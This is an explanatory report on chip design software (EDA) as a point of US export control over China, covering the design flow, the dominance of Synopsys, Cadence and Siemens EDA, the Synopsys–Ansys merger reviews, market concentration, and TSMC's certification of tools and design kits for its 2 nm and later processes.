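# Chip Design Software as a Point of Control: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and China

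## What chip design software does, who sells it, and how its export is regulated

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, along with some special hardware, that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips before manufacture. Three companies sell most of it: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based business owned by Germany's Siemens. Almost every advanced chip is designed with their tools, including chips from Chinese companies. Since 2019 the United States has used that dependence against parts of China's technology industry, first against Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, and later against wider groups of buyers. In May 2025 it halted most sales of design software to China, then withdrew the order within six weeks.

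Often one company designs a chip and another makes it. Nvidia and AMD own no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Foundries include TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in China. Each offers several process nodes, which are generations of its manufacturing process. Nodes are labeled with nominal sizes such as 28 nm or 2 nm, though no part of a "2 nm" transistor need measure two nanometers. The newest nodes are called the leading edge. Design software turns a description of what a chip should do into shapes that a particular factory can print.

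### From a written description to a finished layout

AMD's MI455X, an AI accelerator, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package), according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Work on such a chip begins with a specification of what it must compute, how fast and on how much power. Engineers then turn the specification into text rather than drawing the transistors.

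The text is code in a hardware description language, usually SystemVerilog. It looks like a computer program but describes physical parts that all operate at once. *Week 11 Part 1*, a Harvard course text by Janapa Reddi and Tschand (2024), gives the example of a counter, in which about ten lines state that an eight-bit register (a small memory) goes back to zero on a reset signal and otherwise adds one at each tick of the clock. Engineers call this register-transfer level code, or RTL, because it specifies what data moves between registers on every tick, but not which transistors move it. A modern processor takes millions of lines. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most large chips, only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL is custom work by the design team. The rest is reused or licensed blocks, such as a memory controller from Synopsys or a processor core from Arm. Before the team goes further,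 a tool called a linter checks the code for mistakes.

Next the team checks whether the code describes the right chip. A simulator runs the RTL with a testbench, a second program that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The simulator records what the design did and where it went wrong. Nobody could write enough test cases by hand, so engineers usually set the legal limits of the inputs and have the tool generate millions of random combinations within them. Formal verification tools either prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input or return a counterexample, but these proofs do not scale to a whole chip, so engineers use them for small, critical parts. Engineers cannot patch finished silicon the way they patch software, and Wong and colleagues report that verification takes up to 70 percent of the effort on a project.

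Simulating a large chip design in software is very slow. Engineers can instead load the same RTL into an emulator, a cabinet of specialized hardware that acts as a working stand-in for the chip and runs roughly a thousand times faster than a simulation. Programmers can start Linux on it and test their drivers months before the first real chip exists. Emulators are the main hardware product in EDA, and vendors physically ship them to customers.

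Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits with a known layout and known behavior on one process node. The synthesis tool selects them from a library, using the designers' targets for speed, area and power. For the counter, the netlist contains eight flip-flops (one-bit memories) and some logic gates that add one. The same RTL has an enormous number of correct translations, which differ in speed, area and power, and faster cells generally take more area and power. The library for TSMC's 2 nm node alone holds tens of thousands of cells. After synthesis, an equivalence checker proves that the netlist does the same thing as the RTL. Engineers run it again after each major change, partly to catch errors that the design tools introduce.

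Place-and-route tools turn the netlist, which has no geometry, into a layout that gives every cell a position and every wire a path. To do this they also need the foundry's process design kit, a set of files that describes one manufacturing process to the tools. Engineers first settle a floorplan with the large blocks and the power grid. The tool then arranges the cells, builds the network that carries the clock signal and runs the wires through up to 19 layers of metal. Wire length matters because a signal at 3 GHz has only 333 picoseconds to get from one register to the next, and Janapa Reddi and Tschand put the delay of a single long wire at 10 to 100 picoseconds. If a path is too slow, the tool can swap in a stronger cell or shorten the wire, but this may well slow down another path. On a complex design, the team can spend months repeating these adjustments.

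Signoff is the final set of checks before manufacture. Software reports violations in the layout, and the team repairs it until it passes. A timing tool adds up the delays along every path. A power tool checks whether the voltage sags anywhere when many transistors switch at once. Layout checking, or physical verification, has two main parts. A design rule check compares every shape with the foundry's limits on width, spacing and density. A second check extracts the circuit from the finished layout and compares it with the netlist, in case a wire is missing or two wires touch that shouldn't.

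The next step is tape-out, named after the magnetic tape that once carried the data to the factory. Engineers export the layout as a file that lists every shape on every layer, usually in a 1978 format called GDSII, and send it to the foundry. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer, and returns the first chips some months later. A serious mistake at this point means making new masks. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the cost of redoing them at $50 million to $100 million at the leading edge, with a delay of 6 to 12 months.

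For most of these steps the choice comes down to two or three products, going by Wong and colleagues' survey:

| Kind of tool | Leading products |
|---|---|
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys), Xcelium (Cadence), Questa (Siemens EDA) |
| Emulation hardware | Palladium (Cadence), ZeBu (Synopsys) |
| Formal verification | JasperGold (Cadence), VC Formal (Synopsys) |
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys), Genus (Cadence) |
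| Placement and routing | IC Compiler II and Fusion Compiler (Synopsys), Innovus (Cadence) |
| Timing signoff | PrimeTime (Synopsys), Tempus (Cadence) |
| Power signoff | RedHawk-SC (Synopsys), Voltus (Cadence) |
| Layout checking | Calibre (Siemens EDA), IC Validator (Synopsys), Pegasus (Cadence) |

### Why nobody does this by hand

In the 1960s and 1970s, people drew chips by hand. Engineers sketched layouts on graph paper, and technicians used knives to cut the shapes out of red film, which was then photographed and reduced in size. Intel's 8080 processor of 1974, which had a few thousand transistors, was made this way. Drawing the 320 billion transistors in the MI455X by hand would take one person about 10,000 years, at one transistor per second without stopping.

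More engineers would not solve the problem, because the parts of a chip constrain one another. Kundojjala and colleagues count more than 25,000 design rules that a foundry imposes at 3 nm, and the layout has to satisfy all of them at once. Moving a wire to satisfy one rule can break another or make a signal arrive late.

The chip must also work even though some transistors come out of the factory faster than others and the supply voltage and temperature vary. Engineers combine these variations into "corners", such as slow transistors at 10 percent below the normal voltage on a hot day, and check the timing of the whole chip at each one. A design had to pass at 5 to 7 corners at 28 nm and must pass at 20 to 30 or more at 3 nm, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. They say manual design stopped being practical at the 65 nm node in the mid-2000s. Designers of analog circuits, which handle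 continuous signals such as radio, still place many transistors one at a time, but they do so in EDA software and need similar checks at the end.

### The vendors and the size of the market

Kundojjala and colleagues put 2025 revenue at about $8 billion for Synopsys ($7.05 billion in the company's own fiscal year, which ends in the autumn) and $5.30 billion for Cadence. They estimate $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion for Siemens's EDA business, for which Siemens does not publish separate results. Together, the three earned roughly $16 billion in a market of about $18 billion for EDA and licensed design blocks, so Kundojjala and colleagues say they hold over 85 percent. That share is probably slightly too high, because Synopsys's total includes Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that it bought in July 2025, and many of Ansys's customers build aircraft and cars. Kleinhans (2022),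 in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, used a figure of more than 75 percent.

Kleinhans's paper notes that only the big three sell a full flow, a set of tools that covers every step from written description to tape-out, for all types of chips. This may matter more than their share of revenue. Chip design involves more than 40 steps, and a smaller vendor can do well by selling a good tool for one of them. Customers regularly mix tools from different suppliers.

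The chip design software industry is small compared with the chip industry that depends on it. The design market was $18 billion in 2025. Chip companies sold $403.3 billion worth of chips in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026), and Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports $517.7 billion for the third. Design revenue in the second quarter was $5.71 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* (2026). That figure, which includes circuit-board tools and services, is about 1.4 percent of chip sales in the same quarter.

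EDA revenue has been falling relative to chip sales, mostly because chip sales have grown so fast. Kleinhans writes that for more than two decades, EDA revenue without the licensed blocks was about 2 percent of chip sales. The ESD Alliance, a trade body that collects revenue figures from the vendors in confidence, recorded $5.75 billion for the first quarter of 2026, of which $2.33 billion was for licensed blocks. The remaining $3.4 billion equals a little over 1 percent of that quarter's chip sales. EDA would appeal to a government looking for pressure points because it has very few suppliers, chip designers cannot do without it, and restricting it puts only a modest amount of trade at risk. Kleinhans describes the ideal chokepoint in similar terms and adds high barriers to entry, which EDA also has.

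Customers mostly rent these tools. Under the older model, a company bought a perpetual license and paid another 15 to 20 percent a year for updates, which it could skip in a bad year while still using the old version. Between roughly 2005 and 2015, the vendors moved customers to licenses that typically run for a fixed term and include updates. The tool checks for a valid license key before it runs, so a customer that stops paying loses access. Large customers sign multi-year agreements for a broad portfolio of tools, or buy a pool of capacity that any of their engineers can use. Synopsys and Cadence get 70 to 83 percent of their revenue from time-based arrangements, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. The vendors made the change for commercial reasons, but it also affects what a government can do with an export ban. A company that owned its tools could keep using them indefinitely, whereas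 one that rents them can, at least in principle, use them only until the term ends.

### A sale to China under US export law

The US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technical information are the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Suppose that a vendor in California wants to sell a place-and-route tool to a company in Shanghai that designs chips for washing machines. Nothing crosses the border in a box, since the customer downloads the program from a server in the United States. In law that download is an export all the same. Siemens EDA faces the same rules for the software it develops in the United States, because American-origin software stays under American jurisdiction whoever owns the seller. (A further provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends the controls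 to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software.)

The vendor's compliance staff first identify the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which corresponds to an entry on BIS's control list. The ECCN determines which destinations need an export license, the government's permission to supply the item. Most design software falls under ECCN 3D991. The 3 stands for electronics, the D stands for software, and the 991 marks an entry in the list's lowest tier, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. In the companion entry, 3E991, the E stands for technology, which in the regulations means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. 3E991 can therefore cover technical documents or the advice a vendor's engineer gives a customer over the phone.

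For both entries, the anti-terrorism control requires an export license for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and China is not among them. The Shanghai company can therefore ordinarily get its tool and the related support without a license from BIS. Some American politicians have wanted to change this. Kleinhans cites a letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul in connection with the idea of requiring an export license for every sale of EDA software to China. A few tools do carry stricter codes, including, since 2022, certain software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), the type used in the newest processes, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides.

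A sale can require an export license because of who the buyer is or what it does, even when the software's classification alone would not require one. BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license. Huawei has been on it since May 2019. For most listed companies, the requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including products that other buyers in China could get without a license. A vendor also needs a license to sell 3D991 software to a military end user in China, even one that is not on any list, and to some buyers involved in advanced chipmaking or supercomputing. The regulations treat deliberately ignoring obvious warning signs about a customer as knowledge, so a vendor that does so cannot later claim ignorance.

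When the rules require an export license, the vendor applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. For many companies on the Entity List, BIS starts with a presumption of denial.

BIS can also impose a new license requirement without changing its published rules. The regulations allow it to inform a company by letter that a particular product, customer or destination now requires an export license. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect when the company receives it, without public notice or a comment period. It binds only the recipient, so a competitor that has not received a letter may keep selling the same kind of tool to the same customer. If the California vendor received a letter covering 3D991 software for all of China, it would have to withhold the Shanghai download until BIS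 granted a license, even though the customer still made only chips for washing machines.

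## How Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens came to hold the market

Through the 1970s, chipmakers that wanted design software usually had to write it themselves. IBM, Texas Instruments and Intel each employed programmers to build tools for its own engineers, so each paid the full cost of solving much the same problems. An independent vendor could write a tool once and sell it to all of them. The three vendors that now lead the market began doing this in the 1980s, each at a different step of the design process.

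Engineers from Tektronix, an instrument maker, founded Mentor Graphics in 1981 to sell software for drawing and simulating circuits. Its main rivals, Daisy and Valid, built their own computers to run their programs. Mentor used standard Apollo workstations, so it could concentrate on software. Synopsys started in 1986, when a group from General Electric began selling logic synthesis software. Two young companies that made layout tools merged in 1988 to form Cadence.

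Mentor was the largest of the three at first, with revenue of $380 million in 1989, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Its managers then decided to rewrite the entire product suite as "Release 8.0". The project ran years late, and Cadence overtook Mentor in software revenue while customers waited. In April 1991 Mentor reported its first quarterly loss. It then lost $61.6 million in a year and cut 15 percent of its staff. When the software shipped in 1992, it was slow and full of bugs. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that no startup can replicate a design platform by writing one from scratch. One botched project is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though no newcomer has since built a full design flow to match those of the big three.

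Mentor recovered partly through Calibre, its layout checker. Cadence's Dracula had led that category but struggled as chips grew. Calibre displaced it in the late 1990s by using the repetition in a layout to avoid checking every copy of a cell separately.

Synopsys dominated synthesis but was weak in the next step, place and route. This weakness became serious around 2000. Transistors had shrunk so far that wire delays mattered as much as cell delays, and a synthesis tool could no longer predict timing well without information about the layout. In 2002 Synopsys bought Avanti (styled "Avant!"), Cadence's main challenger in place and route. Former Cadence engineers had founded Avanti, which had pleaded no contest in 2001 to criminal charges over stolen Cadence source code. Synopsys inherited Cadence's civil lawsuit against Avanti and paid $265 million to settle it. In 2012 Synopsys bought Magma,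 a younger place-and-route company, for about $500 million.

Cadence tried to buy Mentor in June 2008, mostly with borrowed money. It withdrew in August, saying that it could not raise the capital and that Mentor's board would not negotiate. Cadence's own revenue fell 36 percent in a single year, and a new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, took over in January 2009. Even so, few customers left for a competitor. At the end of 2008 the 50 largest semiconductor companies all still used Virtuoso, Cadence's software for analog design. The company's revenue grew 71 percent between 2009 and 2013.

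Mentor stayed independent for another eight years despite pressure from investors. Carl Icahn offered about $1.86 billion for it in 2011, and the hedge fund Elliott Management pushed for a sale in 2016. Siemens, which already sold software for designing cars and factories, bought Mentor for $4.5 billion in 2017 and renamed it Siemens EDA in 2021.

### The Synopsys–Ansys merger

In January 2024 Synopsys agreed to buy Ansys for about $35 billion. Ansys's software simulates physical effects such as heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic fields, and the company also owned the power signoff tool RedHawk. Engineers increasingly build large chips from several dies in one package, which can overheat or warp, so they want to run such simulations early in the design. When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked customers to name their main suppliers of chip design software, they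 frequently named Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens and Ansys, and the merger reduced those four companies to three.

The CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025) nevertheless found a competition problem in only three product markets, because the two companies mostly sold different products. Ansys added about 3 percentage points to Synopsys's share of EDA tools. The three markets were optics software (for designing lenses and screens), photonics software (for devices that carry signals as light) and tools that estimate a chip's power consumption from its RTL code. The complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Synopsys, Inc., and ANSYS, Inc*, put the companies' combined 2023 shares at about 100 percent in optics software, over 60 percent in photonics software and over 70 percent in the power-estimation tools.

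The authorities all settled on the same sales:

| Authority | Date of approval or settlement | Businesses to sell | Lasting conditions on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | January 10, 2025 | Synopsys's optics and photonics software; Ansys's PowerArtist (RTL power analysis) | None |
| CMA, United Kingdom | March 2025 | The same | None |
| FTC, United States | May 28, 2025 | The same, to Keysight Technologies | None |
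| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), China | July 14, 2025 | The same | Yes, for at least ten years |

None of them required the sale of a tool from the main chip design sequence, and Synopsys acquired RedHawk when the merger closed on July 17, 2025. The FTC (2025) had proposed that the sales to Keysight be completed within ten days of closing, but Synopsys (2025) did not announce the last approval for them until October 10.

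China's review was unusual because the merger fell below the revenue level at which companies must file. *Below Notification Thresholds ≠ No Risk* (2025), by the law firm Fangda Partners, puts Ansys's 2023 revenue in mainland China and Hong Kong at about 785 million yuan, against a threshold of 800 million. SAMR used a power it had gained in 2022 to demand a filing anyway.

SAMR's conditions on conduct mostly concern supply. According to a summary by another law firm, Slaughter and May's *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, Synopsys must honor its existing contracts, supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and not tie the two companies' products together. It must also keep supporting standard file formats and maintain its agreements on making its tools work with other vendors' tools. Huld, in *SAMR's Extraterritorial M&A Review*, adds that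 Synopsys may not refuse to renew a Chinese customer's contract, and that it must sign new agreements with other EDA vendors when Chinese customers support this in writing. Such agreements could help Chinese toolmakers, whose products often have to work alongside a Synopsys flow. SAMR kept one further condition secret.

### Did the trade dispute delay China's approval?

Approval came less than two weeks after Washington withdrew its halt on sales of design software to China. In June the Financial Times had reported a delay. One of its sources blamed the American sales ban, while another said the deal was complex and the delay had no direct link with the trade war (relayed in Design & Reuse, 2025).

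Chinese law gives SAMR up to 180 days to review a filing once it has accepted it, but SAMR can pause that period. It opened the formal review on December 5, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation announced investigation into Synopsys' acquisition*, so without a pause the period would have ended on June 3, 2025. Fangda Partners report that SAMR paused it for 57 days. If that was a single pause, it must have begun by about May 18 to end before the approval on July 14. The American order came in the last ten days of May, so it could not have caused such a pause, though it could have prolonged it. Earlier moves in the same dispute could also have contributed, since the two countries had been raising tariffs on each other in April.

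A 57-day pause is also short by SAMR's standards. Emch (2025), in *2025: The Year Chinese Merger Control Came Back!*, finds that SAMR has paused the review clock in around 80 percent of the cases since 2022 that ended in conditions or a prohibition, and that about half of those pauses lasted more than six months.

It is less clear whether politics drove SAMR's other approvals that summer. On June 12 it cleared the purchase of Viterra, a grain trader, by Bunge, which is based in the United States. SAMR had resumed its review only six days earlier, after a pause of more than 11 months, and American and Chinese negotiators reached a tentative truce in London that same week. The timing suggests a political motive, but on June 30 SAMR also cleared a merger of two Japanese air cargo companies after an even longer pause, and the truce does not obviously explain that approval.

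The trade dispute probably affected the last few weeks of the Synopsys review. The 2025 order is unlikely to have influenced the decision to open the review, because SAMR had demanded the filing a year earlier, on May 14, 2024. American export controls were already part of the case then. O'Melveny's *China's SAMR Tests Its 'Call In' Power in Synopsys/Ansys* (2024) cites reports that Chinese customers had complained to SAMR about bundling and about the effect of US export restrictions on their supply. The conditions on renewals and supply address those complaints fairly directly.

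Merger review gives Beijing some leverage over the companies that Washington uses against it. SAMR can hold up a deal worth many times what the buyer earns in China, and its conditions last for years. In December 2024 it began investigating whether Nvidia had broken commitments it made to win approval for its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025) compares that case with Synopsys's. If Washington stopped sales to China again, Synopsys would have to obey, and SAMR could accuse it of breaking its promise to supply. Cadence and Siemens made no such promise in this case.

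### Why so few vendors remain

Design software costs about the same to develop whether ten companies use it or a hundred. Synopsys spent nearly $2 billion on research and development in 2023, according to the CMA. Kundojjala and colleagues put such spending at 34 percent of revenue for Synopsys, 30 percent for Cadence and an estimated 25 to 28 percent for Siemens EDA. The customers are few and large, and Intel alone provided 17.9 percent of Synopsys's revenue in fiscal 2017. A newcomer would need 11 percent of an $18 billion market just to cover a research budget the size of Synopsys's, and no vendor outside the big three has more than 5 percent of any core category.

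Vendors must also adapt their tools to each new process node and have the foundry certify them. Customers find it hard to leave. A team that changes its synthesis tool has to redo place and route, signoff and layout checking with the new output, so it will rarely switch in the middle of a project. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that vendors keep more than 95 percent of customers each year for core tools and more than 99 percent for signoff and analog tools. The FTC complaint describes EDA development as capital-intensive and says customers face high switching costs in the three markets it examined.

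Research costs only partly explain why the same companies lead in so many categories. The CMA found that customers cannot replace a tool with one that has a different function, so a specialist only has to match the spending on a single product. Many specialists appeared, and the large vendors bought them. Cadence got its formal verification tool, JasperGold, by buying Jasper in 2014. Synopsys got the ZeBu emulator by buying EVE in 2012, and its IC Compiler descends from Avanti's products. Mentor made at least 15 purchases between 1995 and 2015. Synopsys bought seven EDA businesses in two years, according to the CMA.

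The vendors developed most of the tools with the highest market shares in-house, including Synopsys's Design Compiler and PrimeTime and Mentor's Calibre. Acquisitions seem to better explain why each vendor covers so many design steps than why it dominates any one of them. They may also have removed future rivals, but no one can know how large the acquired startups would have become.

Bundling is the most disputed explanation. The 50 to 100 largest customers make one annual payment for a portfolio of tools under multi-year agreements, and Kundojjala and colleagues argue that these contracts entrench the big vendors. A customer whose Synopsys agreement already includes a synthesis tool has little reason to try Cadence's, and its finance department may not know how much it pays for synthesis. Prices rise 3 to 7 percent a year under the contract, and a customer that threatens to leave typically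 gets a discount of 15 to 25 percent and stays.

Customers, however, overwhelmingly told the CMA that quality and technical capability were very important, and that whether a supplier offered a portfolio was less important. Large customers choose what they consider the best tool for each step, whoever sells it. The CMA concluded that Synopsys would have no incentive to force them to buy Ansys's tools in a bundle, because it would lose more business than it gained.

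The CMA's evidence deserves more weight on how customers choose, since it came from the buyers themselves. It is weaker on the effect of existing contracts, because the CMA was mainly asking what would happen after one merger. Market shares also suggest that bundles have limits. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Innovus took 10 to 15 percentage points of the place-and-route market from Synopsys, the larger vendor with the broader digital portfolio. The evidence best supports research costs combined with switching costs as the explanation for the market's concentration, followed by acquisitions. Bundled contracts probably help the vendors keep customers, but there is less reason to think they caused the concentration.

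### How concentrated the market is

Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

In 2025, revenues were about $8.0 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and $2.35 billion for Siemens EDA (the middle of the estimated range). In an $18 billion market, their shares were 44.4, 29.4 and 13.1 percent. The squares of these shares are roughly 1,975, 867 and 170, which add up to about 3,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration. The smaller vendors would add at most about 60 if none has more than 5 percent.

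That result is too high because Synopsys's total includes Ansys sales, while the $18 billion market excludes general simulation software. Kundojjala and colleagues say that Synopsys grew about 3 percent in its 2025 fiscal year excluding Ansys, compared with a reported 15 percent. This implies revenue of around $6.3 billion, which lowers Synopsys's share to 35 percent and the HHI to about 2,270. This HHI is still rough, partly because Cadence also sells some simulation software, but it is well above 1,800.

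Market shares within a single category are much higher. The table shows Kundojjala and colleagues' estimates, using the midpoint of the range where two products compete closely.

| Category | Estimated shares | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signoff | PrimeTime (Synopsys) above 90% | At least 8,100 |
| Layout checking | Calibre (Siemens EDA) above 85% | At least 7,200 |
| Logic synthesis | Design Compiler (Synopsys) 84–85% | 7,100 |
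| Emulation hardware | Palladium (Cadence) 55–60%, ZeBu (Synopsys) 35–40% | 4,700 |
| Simulation | VCS (Synopsys) 45–50%, Xcelium (Cadence) 40–45% | 4,100 |

These figures are more relevant to a chip designer than the index for the whole market, because a simulator can't replace a timing tool. They still understate how exposed a buyer in China is. The HHI treats the three vendors as competitors, but a US export order can stop all three from selling to China at once, and the buyer then can't switch from Synopsys's timing tool to Cadence's.

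Published figures for the big three's combined share run from about 70 percent to over 85 percent, mostly because they measure different things. The revenues above give them 87 percent of the $18 billion market with Ansys's sales included and 78 percent without. The ESD Alliance's broader count, which includes circuit-board tools and services, implies sales of about $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or about $20 billion a year. The three vendors' share of that is about 77 percent with Ansys and 69 percent without. RCR Wireless' *Synopsys suspends China sales; Ansys merger gets FTC nod* cites a Financial Times figure of 80 percent, which is the three companies' share of sales in China only.

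## TSMC's 2-nanometer process: why a new chip needs certified tools

Market shares do not show whether a chip designer could do without Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. That depends largely on the foundry, since a layout has no value until a factory agrees to print it. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and its announcements and the toolmakers' give dates for most of the steps that prepared its 2 nm process, N2. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Two newer processes help where the N2 record is thin. A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, was due to enter production in the second half of 2026, and A14 is due in 2028. (The names stand for 16 and 14 ångströms, or 1.6 and 1.4 nm, and are as nominal as "2 nm".)

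### How TSMC and the toolmakers prepared N2

N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors. In its 3 nm process, the gate covers only three sides of an upright fin. A tool that assumes the older transistor miscalculates the speed and power of the new one. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC: Ecosystem for 2nm Chip Development Is Nearing Completion*, writes that toolmakers had to build their products from scratch. That is probably too strong, since designers use Innovus, IC Validator and Calibre at both 3 nm and N2, but much inside those programs had to change.

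TSMC therefore had to share process data before it had finished the process. Such early data consists of provisional layout rules and predictions of how the transistors and wires will behave. Dan Kochpatcharin, then head of design infrastructure at TSMC, told a conference in October 2023 that the company could work with toolmakers on N2 "two years in advance". Kundojjala and colleagues give a similar figure, 24 months before production, for the joint development of design kits in general. Work on N2 seems to have started earlier, because Synopsys (2023) announced its first N2 design flows on April 25, about two and a half years before volume production, and must have had TSMC's data for some time by then.

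Synopsys (2023) announced on September 25 that TSMC had certified its digital and analog flows for N2, and that the digital flow had already produced several test-chip tape-outs. A test chip carries sample circuits, memories and single transistors for engineers to measure. Making one also tests the tools on a real layout. Cadence announced its latest N2 certification the same month and said customers were already designing with the N2 kits.

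Ready-made circuit blocks took longer to arrive than the tools. Shilov reports that in October 2023 designers still had no N2 versions of non-volatile memory or of the interfaces that connect a chip to other parts, so any design that needed them had to wait. Synopsys later announced in *First-Pass Silicon Success on TSMC's N2 Process* that its USB and MIPI interface blocks had worked on the first attempt.

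TSMC measures the current through transistors of many sizes on early wafers, at different voltages and temperatures, and adjusts its models until a circuit simulator reproduces the results. Timing tools use faster approximations, because nobody could simulate a whole chip transistor by transistor. Engineers check a timing tool by comparing its delays for sample paths with the simulator's. Most tools therefore match measured silicon only indirectly, through the simulator. The simulators need approval too, and Siemens (2026) reports that TSMC has certified the accuracy of Siemens's Solido simulators for N2P, A16 and A14.

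As the models improve, TSMC issues new versions of the design kit. The kit for N3A, a 3 nm process for cars, followed the usual sequence, with version 0.9 in 2024 and version 1.0 in 2025. TSMC (2026) expected production to start in 2026. Designers can do most of their work on version 0.9, but they may have to repair the layout if a rule changes.

Toolmakers certify their tools against a particular version of a process's design kit. By late 2024, all the main Cadence and Synopsys tools had passed on version 0.9 of the kit for N2P, an improved N2, according to a Tom's Hardware article on TSMC's European partner forum. Smaller companies had to wait, but TSMC's closest partners had started sooner, with earlier kits and unfinished tools. The article gives Apple as the likely example of such a partner.

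Across four processes, certification has come roughly one and a quarter to two years or more ahead of production:

| Process | First certified tools announced | Volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | By September 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | At least two years |
| N2P | By late 2024 | Planned for second half of 2026 | About two years or more |
| A16 | By April 2025 | Planned for second half of 2026 | At least 15 months |
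| A14 | By April 2026 (Calibre and Siemens's simulators) | Planned for 2028 | At least 20 months |

The early stages are clearest for A14, which TSMC announced in April 2025. That month Synopsys (2025) described its work on A14 flows as initial development. In September Synopsys (2025) expected the first kit before the end of the year, as did Cadence in an announcement carried by I-Connect007. Calibre was certified for A14 by April 2026. Layout checking probably comes early because every trial layout has to pass it. In July 2026 Cadence (2026) was still working with TSMC on the A14 kit, and Siemens EDA's place-and-route tool was still going through certification.

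Once TSMC has certified enough tools, it publishes reference flows, which are tested recipes for using them in sequence. Most customers can then follow with their own designs. TSMC released reference flows for N2P in 2024 and for A16 in 2025. According to Design & Reuse, about 25 customer designs for 2 nm were final in 2026 and more than 70 others were in development.

This cycle matters for export controls because a company that loses updates cannot move to the next process, though it can keep designing for the processes its current software supports as long as that software still works. For A16's backside wiring, for example, Cadence and TSMC developed what Cadence calls completely new implementation and signoff flows, which no older copy of Innovus contains.

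### What a process design kit contains

Engineers often use "PDK" (process design kit) to mean everything a foundry supplies about a process. TSMC uses the term more narrowly and counts the kits separately from cell libraries and the "technology files" for individual tools. By 2025 it had provided customers with more than 58,000 technology files and around 4,000 kits, for processes from 500 nanometers down to A16. There are so many partly because one process comes in several variants, and partly because competing tools need the same information in different forms.

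| Part | Purpose | Who writes it | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout rule files | Check shapes; compare the layout with the netlist | Foundry, with help from toolmakers | A different language for each checker |
| Transistor models | Simulate currents and switching | Foundry | Often public equations with secret numbers |
| Extraction files | Calculate the resistance and capacitance of wires | Foundry; the toolmaker's software converts them | A different file for each tool |
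| Place-and-route files | Describe the layers and the rules for wiring | Foundry and toolmakers | Open formats plus additions for each tool |
| Cell libraries | Give the size, speed and power of each standard cell | Foundry, or a supplier such as Synopsys | Mostly open |

A layout rule might require two wires on one layer to be at least a certain distance apart, and further apart if either is unusually wide. The foundry writes its rules in a manual, with text and drawings, and somebody must then turn each one into code that a checker can run. Calibre uses a language called SVRF and IC Validator uses one called PXL, so a rule file for one won't work in the other without translation. Leading-edge processes have so many rules that a translation takes a lot of testing, and an error in it can let a faulty layout through or reject a good one.

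Transistor models depend less on any one vendor. The University of California, Berkeley, publishes BSIM-CMG, a widely used set of equations that covers both fin and gate-all-around transistors. Simulators from several companies support it. TSMC supplies the values of the equations' hundreds of parameters for its own transistors and keeps them confidential, because a competitor could use them to learn how well the process performs.

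Extraction files specify how thick each metal layer is, how far it lies from its neighbors and what insulates it. A tool needs this data to calculate how much a wire slows a signal. The files also reveal a great deal about how the foundry builds a chip. The leading extraction tools, Synopsys's StarRC and Cadence's Quantus, each use their own compiled version, so a new toolmaker cannot just read a competitor's file and needs the underlying data from the foundry.

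The cell libraries mostly use open formats. Liberty, which records a cell's timing and power, began at Synopsys, and LEF, which records its outline and pin positions, began at Cadence, but other vendors' tools can read both. Analog kits have traditionally been more restrictive. They include small programs that draw a transistor at whatever size the engineer requests, and many foundries write these in SKILL, a Cadence language that works with Virtuoso. For N2, Synopsys supplied kits in an "interoperable" format, which tools from more than one vendor can use.

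Secrecy may keep out new toolmakers more than file formats do. Customers must sign confidentiality agreements before downloading a leading-edge kit, although a few foundries openly publish kits for much older processes. Toolmakers also need access, which they get at TSMC through the EDA Alliance, whose members receive what TSMC calls "technical insights" for validating their tools. A startup could write an excellent extraction program but be unable to test it on N2 unless TSMC or one of its customers agreed to help.

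### What TSMC certifies, and the special position of Calibre

TSMC certifies each tool for a specific function on a specific process. Its certification list for the A14 process has 13 functions, including place and route, timing, power, layout checking, wire extraction and circuit simulation. The A16 list adds thermal analysis. In April 2026, TSMC named only Cadence, Siemens EDA and Synopsys as partners in its "full-line" certification program.

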